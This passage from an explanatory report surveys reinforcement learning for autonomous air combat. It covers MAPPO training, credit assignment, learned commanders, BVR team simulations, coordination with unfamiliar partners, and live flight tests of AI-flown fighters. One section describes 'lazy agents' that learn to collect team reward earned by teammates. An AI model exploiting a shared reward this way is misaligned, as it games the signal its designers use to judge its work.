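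$V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the value of the whole battle, and $\delta_t$ is the surprise at step $t$. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back credit for a surprise spreads. If $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$ and an agent fires a missile that brings a surprise of +5 two steps later, the decision to fire gets 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 of credit. If the surprise came 70 steps later, less than a thousandth of it would reach the decision to fire. For long missile flights, the critic therefore has to learn to recognise a good launch well before the hit.

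The algorithm then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, but only by a limited amount. It adjusts the actor to maximise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the old policy fired 10% of the time in some situation, and firing had an advantage of +4. Raising the probability to 12% makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 4.8. Raising it to 15% makes the ratio 1.5, but the objective stays at 4.8, so going beyond 12% gains nothing on this batch of fights. If the advantage were −4, going below 8% would gain nothing. The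 minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If firing had an advantage of −4 but its probability had risen to 15%, the objective would be the full −6 instead of the clipped −4.8, so training would still push the probability back down.

Policy updates are kept small because recorded fights are good evidence only about policies similar to the one that produced them. In a team, small updates also mean that each agent's teammates change slowly enough for it to adapt. Similar aircraft often share one actor, so every fight gives that actor experience from several aircraft.

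### Who earned the reward

Suppose three uncrewed aircraft attack together. Aircraft A switches on its radar and draws the opponent towards it, B fires from the flank, and C circles out of range. The team scores 8. To find one aircraft's share, an engineer could replay the fight with that aircraft simply holding its course while the other two act as before:

| Aircraft | Action | Team score with the action | Team score without it | Credit |
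|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Draws the opponent with its radar | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| B | Fires from the flank | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | Circles out of range | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The credits add up to 13, more than the team's score, because most of the score depended on A and B together. If all three aircraft received the team's score, C would get 8 for circling. Researchers call an agent that learns to rely on its teammates to earn its reward a *lazy agent*.

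Replaying every fight for every aircraft takes a lot of computation, so some methods train a critic to estimate the score without a given aircraft's action. Basic MAPPO with a shared reward instead compares the result with the critic's single estimate for the team. If that estimate was 6, all three aircraft get an advantage of about +2, including C. Over many fights the error averages out, because the team does just as well when C does something else. But the learning signal gets noisier as the team grows.

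Experiments have given mixed results on whether agents should share rewards. Selmonaj and colleagues tested sharing in two-against-two dogfights with two types of aircraft, an agile one with rockets and a slower one with only a cannon. The team did worse in tests when each agent also received half of its teammate's reward than when each received only its own. With sharing, the agile aircraft collected more reward in training and the slower one less. The researchers took this as a sign of poor credit assignment and possibly lazy agents.

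*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* reports the opposite experience. Agents with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered, so the researchers wrote a reward for the whole team. Its main term is calculated for every pairing of a friendly aircraft with an opponent. For each pairing, they take the angle by which the opponent's nose points away from the friendly aircraft, subtract the angle by which the friendly aircraft's nose points away from the opponent, and divide the result by 180 degrees. The team's reward is the average over all pairings.

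Neither side has strong evidence. The trials of individual rewards were informal, and Selmonaj's fights were heavily simplified. The shared rewards also differed in kind. An agent learns very little about its own flying from a teammate's kill, whereas the angle reward changes as soon as one aircraft turns. In a two-against-two fight, an aircraft that turns from 90 degrees off both opponents to 20 degrees off raises the team's score by 0.19. Sharing a reward may work best when each agent's actions visibly change it.

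### Dogfights with a learned commander

Lockheed Martin's team controlled a single F-16 with two levels of network, one for flying and one for making decisions, and the same idea works for teams. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to fight and another to escape. They froze both and then trained a *commander*, a network that assigns each aircraft a policy and an opponent to attack. The commander helped small teams, but as teams grew, more fights ended in draws and the wins and losses evened out, partly because the commander received data on only the three opponents nearest to each aircraft.

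In the 2025 version by Selmonaj and colleagues, the best commander did worse when it had more opponents to choose from. When it could choose between the two nearest, it won 63.7% of its three-against-three fights and lost 16.2%. When it could choose among the three nearest, it won only 48.2%, perhaps because the extra choice made the task harder to learn. Its opponents also had fight and escape policies, but switched between them at random, fighting about three-quarters of the time. The fights took place at a constant altitude, and every position was known exactly.

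The next version added the third dimension. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used JSBSim, the flight simulator from the AlphaDogfight Trials, with mixed teams of F-16s and older A-4 Skyhawks. The commander, trained only in three-against-three fights, chose among three policies: attack, get behind the opponent, or defend. Each result below comes from 1,000 test fights.

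| Team sizes | With commander: win / draw / loss | Without hierarchy: win / draw / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% / 3% / 7% | 0% / 2% / 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% / 4% / 9% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% / 6% / 11% | 0% / 6% / 94% |

The commander in the table learned with a variant of MAPPO that penalizes large policy changes instead of clipping. With ordinary MAPPO, it did nearly as well, winning 88%, 82% and 80% of the time.

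The opponents picked at random among the group's trained policies, attacking 70% of the time. Both sides could therefore fly about equally well, so the win rate mostly measures the value of choosing a behaviour to suit the situation. The row of zeros is less informative, because the network without a hierarchy had to learn flying and tactics together and also missed the gradual series of opponents that the other policies trained against. The test doesn't show which handicap hurt it more.

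It is also unclear how much of the success comes from teamwork. The commander sees the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft when it chooses a behaviour. Testing a commander that could not see the friendly aircraft would help answer this, but the group did not run that test.

All of this work covers fights within visual range. The 3D version has no missiles, and its cannon hits easily. Any aircraft inside an 8-degree wedge up to 3.5 km long has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. The cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials was only about a quarter as wide and a quarter as long.

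### Team fights beyond visual range

Three projects from 2026 simulate fights with radar and missiles, and only one of them gives a win rate for a team:

| Project | Fights | Opponents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 against 2, four missiles per aircraft | A scripted expert and earlier learned policies; then agents from four rival algorithms | About 90% wins late in training; ahead of all four rivals in a round robin of 1,000 simulations |
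| *BVR Sim* | 1 against 1 tests; 2 against 2 training runs | A fixed scripted opponent in the tests | 1 against 1: 53% wins in an F-16, 45.5% on average in four unfamiliar aircraft |
| *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning* | 2 against 2, six missiles per aircraft | Scripted aircraft that do not adapt | PPO, the single-agent form of MAPPO, earned the highest reward of four algorithms |

Li and colleagues' method, ACE-MAPPO, adds an evolutionary search to MAPPO, which can get stuck on a simple tactic that no small change improves. Every 20 training fights, the program makes five altered copies of the policy and tests each in ten fights. If the best copy beats the original by a set margin, the program moves the original's weights part of the way towards the copy's. The method also replays the most instructive past fights and draws harder opponents from a pool of up to 50 as the agents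 improve.

The rival algorithms were MAPPO, a version of MAPPO with memory, a version with no shared critic, and another evolutionary method. ACE-MAPPO won most heavily against the agents with no shared critic, which fits the argument for centralised training. But all of them had trained against the same kinds of opponents in the same simulator, so the round robin did not test ACE-MAPPO against anything really unfamiliar.

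The 90% figure needs similar care because it comes from training. The win rate was also high when Li and colleagues replaced the changing pool with opponents of fixed difficulty. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning the agents had learned to beat one particular strategy.

ACE-MAPPO's agents also receive no information about their wingmen. Each receives 19 numbers: eight about itself, six about the nearest enemy and five about the nearest incoming missile. The two aircraft therefore cannot respond to each other directly in flight, and any teamwork has to come from behaviour they learned in training. In the fight the researchers illustrate, the aircraft evade missiles, turn back towards the enemy and fire at close range, all of which a lone aircraft could do.

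In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning*, by contrast, both agents receive a shared picture of all four aircraft, which removes much of the partial-observation problem. The learned policy sets heading and airspeed during the engagement, within a controller that still uses scripts for collision avoidance, reactions to threats and formation flying. The reward is based on angles and speed, so a high reward means good positions but not necessarily kills. Brazilian fighter pilots recognised the agents' tactics from recordings but did not fly with the agents.

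*BVR Sim* is useful mainly for mixed teams, because one fight can include several types of aircraft. The learned policy uses the same commands for heading, altitude, speed and firing in every type, and a conventional controller turns these into stick and throttle movements. A policy trained only in an F-16 won none of its 960 fights in an F-22 when the controller kept its F-16 settings, but won 80% with F-22 settings. In the two-against-two runs, one with MAPPO and one with a related algorithm, rewards rose over about 22.5 million steps. *BVR Sim* presents these runs as a check that the software works, not as evidence of coordination.

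These simulators are far from real combat. *BVR Sim* lists electronic warfare, communications, terrain, weather and countermeasures among the things it models incompletely. Jamming and lost messages would make teamwork hard in practice because they cut off the information that aircraft share. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning*, every aircraft stays at one altitude. The projects also use different simulators and opponents, so a 90% win rate in one cannot be compared with a 53% win rate in another. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme aims to bring this kind of team combat to real F-16s.

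### Why good teammates can be bad partners

Every teammate in these tests was a program. Adding a person to the team would change the problem, because the critic's estimates depend on teammates behaving as they did in training.

Suppose the two aircraft that have to fire exactly one missile are flown by agents that trained in pairs. One pair has learned that the left aircraft shoots, and another that the right one does. If an agent from the first pair flies on the left and one from the second flies on the right, both fire. If they swap places, neither does. The mixed team fails every time, although each agent performs perfectly with the partner it trained with.

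Such a rule is a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining pattern of behavior that solves a coordination problem with several workable solutions. Agents acquire conventions in *self-play*, where they train with copies of themselves. Researchers look for the damage these conventions cause by pairing agents that trained separately, a method called *cross-play*.

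The best-known example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Agents that score well with their training partners fail with agents from another training run. Similar failures occur in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

Fighter pilots also follow conventions they learned from instructors and squadron colleagues. An agent trained only with copies of itself has had no chance to learn these conventions, and a high win rate in self-play does not reveal the problem.

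### Training for unfamiliar partners

One remedy, *other-play*, removes arbitrary conventions during training. The agent trains with a copy of itself that sees interchangeable things, such as left and right, randomly swapped. A rule like "left shoots" then fails half the time, so the agent does better with one that the swap doesn't affect, such as "the closer aircraft shoots". But that rule can't settle who shoots when both aircraft are equally close. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents read what their partner is attending to and settle on a shared choice as they play. The aircraft equivalent might be an agent that notices which target the pilot has turned towards.

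Another remedy is to train agents with many different partners, so that they can't rely on a single set of habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens in Overcooked as well as the partners. Its agents never trained in the game's five standard kitchens, while most rival methods trained separately in each one. Its agents still scored significantly better on average with unfamiliar partners. This suggests varying the missions as well as the wingmen when training agents for air combat.

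Agents can also practise with models of people. In *behavioural cloning*, a network learns to copy the moves in recordings of human play, and agents then practise with this clone instead of a person. This is much cheaper than hiring players, but a clone may miss the conventions that matter. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* therefore examines what clones preserve, one convention at a time. Fighter pilots would be harder to clone than video game players because recordings of pilots' tactics are scarce and often secret.

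People often solve the problem more simply, by agreeing on rules beforehand. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use. The models wrote a playing policy as computer code and refined it through self-play. With these conventions, they did better than earlier methods when paired with an unfamiliar Hanabi bot. When the researchers used these policies to guide self-play training, the resulting agents also did best with bots that had learned from human games. Pilots do something similar when they brief a mission, and this seems the most natural of these remedies for an air force, because its tactics are already written down. However, Hanabi players have time to think, and their conventions cover far fewer situations than air combat tactics do.

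Tests with real people are rarer. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played four-minute rounds with three kinds of agent. Teams scored highest with the kind that modelled its partner's strategy and adapted to it. People also rated this agent higher for fluency and trust than one of the others, but they did not trust it significantly more than the third. The researchers slowed all the agents to about the speed of an average player, which would be a serious disadvantage in a dogfight.

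### Pilots as teammates

Very few studies have put a person in a team with learned air combat agents. People have worked with RL agents in at least one simulated air-policing task, but the large experiments on team combat all use programs on both sides. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, call human-AI interaction in such settings "relatively unexplored". They connected their agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, and built a cockpit from which people can fly with or against the agents, but they report no results from pilots.

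A human could take over the role of their commander network and choose which aircraft attack and which defend. But in the 2D version, the network chose each aircraft's orders again about once a second, and sooner if something important happened. A pilot who is also flying could not keep up that pace, so agents trained under a pilot's command would have to learn to manage with fewer and slower orders.

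Pilots also need more from a wingman than help with winning. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes measures of how natural and comfortable an uncrewed aircraft is to fly with. Natural flight means speeds, accelerations and changes of acceleration similar to a human pilot's. The comfort measures are the smallest distance between the two aircraft and the number of times a collision is a risk, with half a nautical mile as an initial threshold. These measures would need adjusting for combat, because close formation flying would keep adding to the collision-risk count and a necessary hard turn away from a missile would be rated unnatural. The researchers planned to check the measures against military pilots' opinions in a simulator, but the paper contains only the proposal.

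Pilots have judged an autonomous aircraft in a calmer setting, where nobody was trying to deceive it or shoot it down. In *Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace*, Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023) asked 26 certified pilots to assess a program that flew among other civil aircraft in a simulator. The program predicted how other aircraft would move and searched ahead through possible manoeuvres, and it performed comparably to a competent human pilot.

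In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges describes a US Air Force training event, outside the simulator, in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E crew each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries. Hodges calls the Valkyries semi-autonomous and does not mention reinforcement learning.

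## What have learned agents done in real aircraft?

In December 2022, a little over two years after the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents from the same DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), flew a real fighter. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. ACE used dogfighting to test whether pilots could trust a learned agent with an aircraft.

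### First flights against simulated opponents

DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers whose agents took part in the test campaign: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, the laboratory that had run the AlphaDogfight contest. The Air Force Research Laboratory also joined the campaign. AI software flew the X-62 for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). A safety pilot was on board, ready to take over.

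The ACE flights used real aircraft, but the opponents and weapons existed only as data. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the agents received the opponent's state directly, perhaps as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits per second. The flights therefore tested whether an agent could handle a real F-16, but, as in AlphaDogfight, the agent did not have to find its opponent.

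The agents worked the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. Designers made the F-16 unstable so that it would turn better, so a flight control computer moves the control surfaces to keep it steady while carrying out the pilot's commands. Search doubts that an agent could succeed by moving the surfaces itself. The X-62A therefore depended on conventional software to stay in the air even when a learned agent was in charge.

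Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A fought a real aircraft for the first time, flying against an F-16 with a human pilot over about two weeks. For safety, the two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have closed that distance in just over a second.

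The AlphaDogfight agents had no peacetime training rules to follow, but the real flights required them because there were people in both aircraft. The ACE team wrote safety algorithms for the agent and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The Debrief lists protocols for avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and for following the rules of combat training. Col. James Valpiani, who then commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said the agents never violated the training rules.

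Engineers can make an agent follow such a rule in two main ways. They can put a penalty in the reward, so that the agent learns to avoid breaking the rule, or add separate software that blocks the forbidden manoeuvre. A record without violations is evidence about the learned policy if they used a penalty, but it may be evidence only about the separate software if they used a block. The officials' statements don't make clear which method the engineers used. A year later, engineers tried a block of this kind on the X-62A with a human flying. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the block held in all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits.

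The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the campaign had only 21 test flights in total. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, an agent that had to be disengaged on one flight in 20, on average, would still have had about a one-in-three chance of completing all 21 without being disengaged.

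Officials would not say who won, citing national security. Valpiani said only that the agents "performed well in general", and Hefron argued that asking who won missed the point of the tests. That is reasonable for a project about flying safely, but without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the 5–0 scores from the simulator carried over to real aircraft.

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during another mock dogfight with a crewed F-16. Shield AI's software flew the X-62A, according to Defense One (2026). The flight was both a test and a public show of confidence, and reporters from the Associated Press and NBC witnessed it. The AP account in Fortune (2024) describes turns at five times the force of gravity, speeds above 550 miles per hour, and passes within 1,000 feet.

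### Missile evasion and a real sensor

In autumn 2025 the X-62A flew in Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America describes about half a dozen flights with at least five agents. A crew of two took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew the jet against a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the missile had hit or missed, or the agent had exceeded a safety limit.

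The agents mostly flew manoeuvres that pilots knew, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot would normally bank left and pull. The manoeuvre would make nobody uncomfortable in an uncrewed aircraft, but a pilot flying beside it would have good reason to expect it to turn right.

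The participants wanted to know whether agents would fly the same way in real aircraft as in simulation, and concluded that the agents did. They did not present the number of missiles evaded as the result, because some scenarios were impossible to survive. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points.

Until the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, the X-62A's agents had received simulated information about their targets. In these tests, the aircraft carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. Infrared sensors detect heat and measure a target's direction well, but unlike radar, they don't measure its distance directly.

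The agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company doesn't say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape, so the figure isn't a success rate. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) shows a crew of two leaving for one of the flights.

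A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an agent from an outside developer on the X-62A and tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Kohler adds in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the aircraft will next get a radar and modern data links. It would need both for team combat beyond visual range.

### VENOM and the AIR programme

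There is only one X-62A, but VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), a joint project of DARPA and the Air Force, converts ordinary F-16s into aircraft that an agent can fly. Six jets have been modified, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). The conversion kit does not change the jet's core software. A pilot in the cockpit can flip a switch to change between human and AI control, as DARPA (2026) explained when it announced the first AI-flown VENOM flight on 16 July.

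Test pilots checked the modified jets in June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. In July, a pilot took off, gave control to the agent, and took control back for the landing. None of the announcements mentions an opponent.

DARPA's AIR programme will use VENOM aircraft to pursue a more ambitious goal, BVR team combat. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, described the steps to Aerospace America. The agents will start with dogfights, then fight single opponents at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Next they will fight two against two, where each agent has to communicate with a wingman, stay out of the wingman's way and share out targets. Finally, they will fight four against four, which new human pilots may need one to two years to master. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare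 and use simulated missiles.

The agents will have to rely on the same sensors as any other F-16. Valpiani said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force work on AI in air combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. This fits the ACE flights, where he said agents had "perfect" information. His statement is harder to reconcile with HAVE HEAT, whose agents had used a live sensor three months before he spoke, though the Air Force did not announce those tests until August.

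Part of the plan has already run in simulation. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes simulated fights within and beyond visual range, which began in 2024 with one aircraft on each side and later had two. Engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions vary. The July flights are the latest real flights that DARPA and the Air Force have described. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still called BVR combat the next step. There are therefore no results from real F-16s yet to compare with the win rates for learned teams in BVR combat.

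### A Gripen over the Baltic

A Swedish fighter had already flown a beyond-visual-range (BVR) test, though without teammates. Saab handed control of a Gripen E to Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, for three flights starting on 28 May 2025. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D on the third flight, on 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire in simulated engagements. The pilot could take over at any time.

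According to Breaking Defense, Centaur tracked the other aircraft with real sensor data ten months before HAVE HEAT did so in the United States. The testers also varied the starting distance, the speed and how much command-and-control data the agent received, according to Rocking Robots. Varying the data is especially useful because an opponent would try to cut it off. The companies published no scores, so it isn't clear how much worse Centaur did with less data.

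According to Army Recognition, Helsing's Antoine Bordes claimed that Centaur had gained the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. That could mean 438,000 hours if the years are counted around the clock, or 10,000 if a pilot flies 200 hours a year. Either way, the practice was in a simulator, and Centaur may have been losing for many of those hours.

### The Chinese drone fight

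China's best-known flight may have come before all of these. The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small uncrewed aircraft, one flown by an onboard agent and the other by a human on the ground. The human moved first, but the agent got behind the human's aircraft and stayed there. The human dived to lure the agent into the ground and tried to make it overshoot. After about 90 seconds, the team stopped the fight because the human could not escape.

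The researchers, from a military aerodynamics centre in Sichuan, did not give the date of the flight, but the journal received their paper on 8 October 2022, two months before the first ACE flights. *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was peer reviewed and discloses more about its method than any of the X-62A announcements. It is weak evidence of combat skill, because the newspaper describes a single fight and a pilot on the ground lacks the view and physical sensations of one in the cockpit. The agent made up to 1,000 decisions a second, and may have used data sent from the ground as well as its own sensors. A small drone costs little to crash, so the team could accept risks that nobody would take with an F-16.

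### Which of these agents used reinforcement learning?

Announcements often mention an "AI agent" without explaining how it learned. Hefron has said ACE used deep reinforcement learning, with millions and sometimes billions of simulated runs. Helsing (2025) says Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning through self-play. It is less certain that the other agents used reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Aircraft | Opponent | Trained by RL? |
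|---|---|---|---|
| ACE agents, 2022–2024 | X-62A | Simulated, then a crewed F-16 | Yes, though perhaps not every agent |
| Have Remy agents, 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missiles | Likely; billions of simulated missions, method unstated |
| HAVE HEAT agent, 2026 | X-62A | Real T-38 | Unclear |
| VENOM agent, 2026 | F-16 | None reported | Unclear, despite the name of the AIR programme |
| Centaur, 2025 | Gripen E | Crewed Gripen D | Yes |
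| Chinese agent, 2022 or earlier | Small drone | Drone with a remote human pilot | Yes |

The qualification about ACE concerns a team from the Air Force and MIT. Search reports that the team trained a *liquid time-constant network* for live flight within six months, much faster than the usual ACE schedule. The name describes the type of network, not how it learned, and other MIT researchers had taught one to navigate by imitating an expert.

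The Air Force Research Laboratory also flew an uncrewed XQ-58A under AI control for more than three hours in 2023, according to Army Recognition. Of these flights, this one is closest to a real uncrewed wingman, since nobody was aboard to take over. But the report gives no details about the software beyond "AI control".

### From simulation to flight

A simulator never matches a real aircraft exactly. Its estimates of lift and drag are approximate, real controls respond late, and real sensors miss things. An agent can do very well in training by exploiting details that are true only in the simulator.

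The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers change the simulated physics from one practice fight to the next. If $\xi$ stands for one set of physical conditions, such as weight, lift and wind, and $G$ is the return, then training looks for the policy that does best on average over all of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\, G(\pi, \xi) \,\right]$$

Training an agent in a wider range of simulated conditions makes it safer against errors in the simulator, but also more cautious than the real aircraft requires. Suppose a simulated aircraft needs 2,000 feet of height to pull out of a steep dive. An agent that trains only in that aircraft may learn to pull out 2,100 feet above the hard deck, because waiting gives it a better shot. If the real aircraft turns 10% wider, it needs 2,200 feet and ends up 100 feet below the hard deck. If engineers instead vary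 the turn by up to 20% either way in training, the aircraft may need as much as 2,400 feet, and the agent learns to pull out at that height if the penalty for crashing is high enough. It then survives in the real aircraft, but gives up its attack 200 feet sooner than it had to.

Have Remy used this method. Its agents first flew through simplified, randomised missile attacks, and the best moved on to more realistic simulators. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that reality would fall within the variations the agents had already met.

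*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* gives the clearest account of how much to vary an aircraft's properties in training, though its aircraft is much smaller, a 2.9 kg drone. The researchers made three flights to measure how the drone responded to its controls. Two of those flights, with the same aircraft and instruments, gave estimates of the elevator's effect on pitch that differed by a quarter. The team judged the measurements good enough and varied the drone's properties by up to 30% in training.

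They also gave the simulated camera realistic faults. Its readings arrived late, and it lost the target for stretches at a time. The chance of detecting a target at a distance of $d$ metres was

$$P(d) = 0.05 + 0.95\, e^{-d/150},$$

which is 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 and 18% at 300. A filter smoothed these detections into an estimate of the target's position, and the team used the same filter with the same settings in training and in flight. When they tried to train the policy on the raw detections, it never learned to intercept.

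The training had ten stages of increasing difficulty, and the agent had to intercept 75% of its targets to advance. It did not get past the eighth stage. After the tests with virtual targets, the policy still intercepted a real drone whose pilot flew evasively. So an agent can fail its hardest simulated tests and still work in the air, if the simulated conditions are harsher than the real ones.

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result. A policy trained on a simulated 0.7 kg drone, with the physics varied by only 10%, also worked on a real drone that weighed over 7 kg. According to Search, though, conclusions from small drones are probably invalid for aircraft as fast and manoeuvrable as an F-16.

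Varied physics doesn't cover faults in the computer that runs the agent, so ACE teams tested first with software alone and then with *hardware in the loop*, where the real flight equipment runs in a simulated world. The hardware tests can reveal rounding differences like PHANG-MAN's, as well as delays.

Any remaining gap shows up in flight, so it matters how quickly engineers can fix the agent. The X-62A has a safety system that hands control back to the pilot when the aircraft nears a limit. Because this system doesn't depend on the agent, engineers can load a new agent without proving again that the aircraft is safe. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said its team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. In Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's engineers reproduced the agents' in-flight behavior in simulation, found the problems there,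 and tested the fixes before the next flight.

When software changes this fast, test results soon apply to versions no longer in use. The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. If engineers retrain an agent after its tenth flight, the results from those ten flights are evidence about the earlier version. Valpiani said in 2024 that there was still no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

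## Which decisions are left to the agent, the pilot and the commander?

In the flight tests of the X-62A and the Gripen, software manoeuvred one aircraft at a time. A team in combat also has to keep its aircraft stable, share out targets, fire weapons and follow a plan made hours earlier. Some of these decisions come many times a second and others about once a day.

### One minute of an engagement

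Suppose the two uncrewed aircraft that the pilot sent ahead to guard a stretch of airspace detect two opponents 70 km away. If every aircraft flies at 300 metres per second, the two sides close at 600 metres per second. For the uncrewed aircraft to fire at 30 km, the team has 67 seconds to identify the opponents, decide which aircraft attacks which opponent, and approve the shots.

In that time, an agent that works the controls as often as PHANG-MAN makes more than 3,000 decisions. A learned commander like the one in Selmonaj and colleagues' dogfights could assign targets 67 times. The pilot, who is also flying a fighter, may make only two decisions about the attack, one for each missile.

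| Decision | Time available | Who makes it now | Known use of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | A fraction of a second | Conventional flight control software | None in the X-62A |
| Manoeuvring | Tenths of a second to a few seconds | Software aboard the uncrewed aircraft | Yes in some test aircraft; unconfirmed for CCAs |
| Sharing out targets | Seconds | The pilot leading the team | In simulation |
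| Releasing a weapon | Seconds to a minute | A person | In simulation |
| Planning the day's missions | Hours, or minutes if the plan breaks down | Staff officers | In research on wargames |

Manoeuvring suits a learned agent best because it requires quick reactions, the agent can practise it as much as needed in a simulator, and engineers can measure the result. Stabilising the aircraft requires even quicker reactions, but conventional software already does it well.

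Either a pilot or an agent could assign targets. There are 24 ways to assign four targets to four aircraft, one each. An experienced pilot can pick a sensible one at a glance, while software can compare all 24 and do so again whenever an opponent turns. DARPA's AIR programme plans to have agents assign targets in its two-against-two fights.

Machines usually make the fast decisions, but a person keeps control of weapon release because a mistake can kill the wrong people, and because of military policy. The agent still influences the choice. When Centaur cued the Gripen's pilot to fire, the software had already chosen the position and the moment. A pilot who refuses such a cue at 30 km may have to deal with an opponent's missile half a minute later. The pilot has the most freedom earlier, when deciding whether to send the aircraft forward.

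### The aircraft on order

The CCA programme will put this division of work into service. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the test versions are called YFQ-42 and YFQ-44). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* describes aircraft that will carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction from pilots. The price is classified, but the goal is about a third of an F-35's, or less than roughly $30 million each.

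When the Air Force placed the orders, it planned to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). If it had only 150 at the end of the decade, it would need another 350 in about two years.

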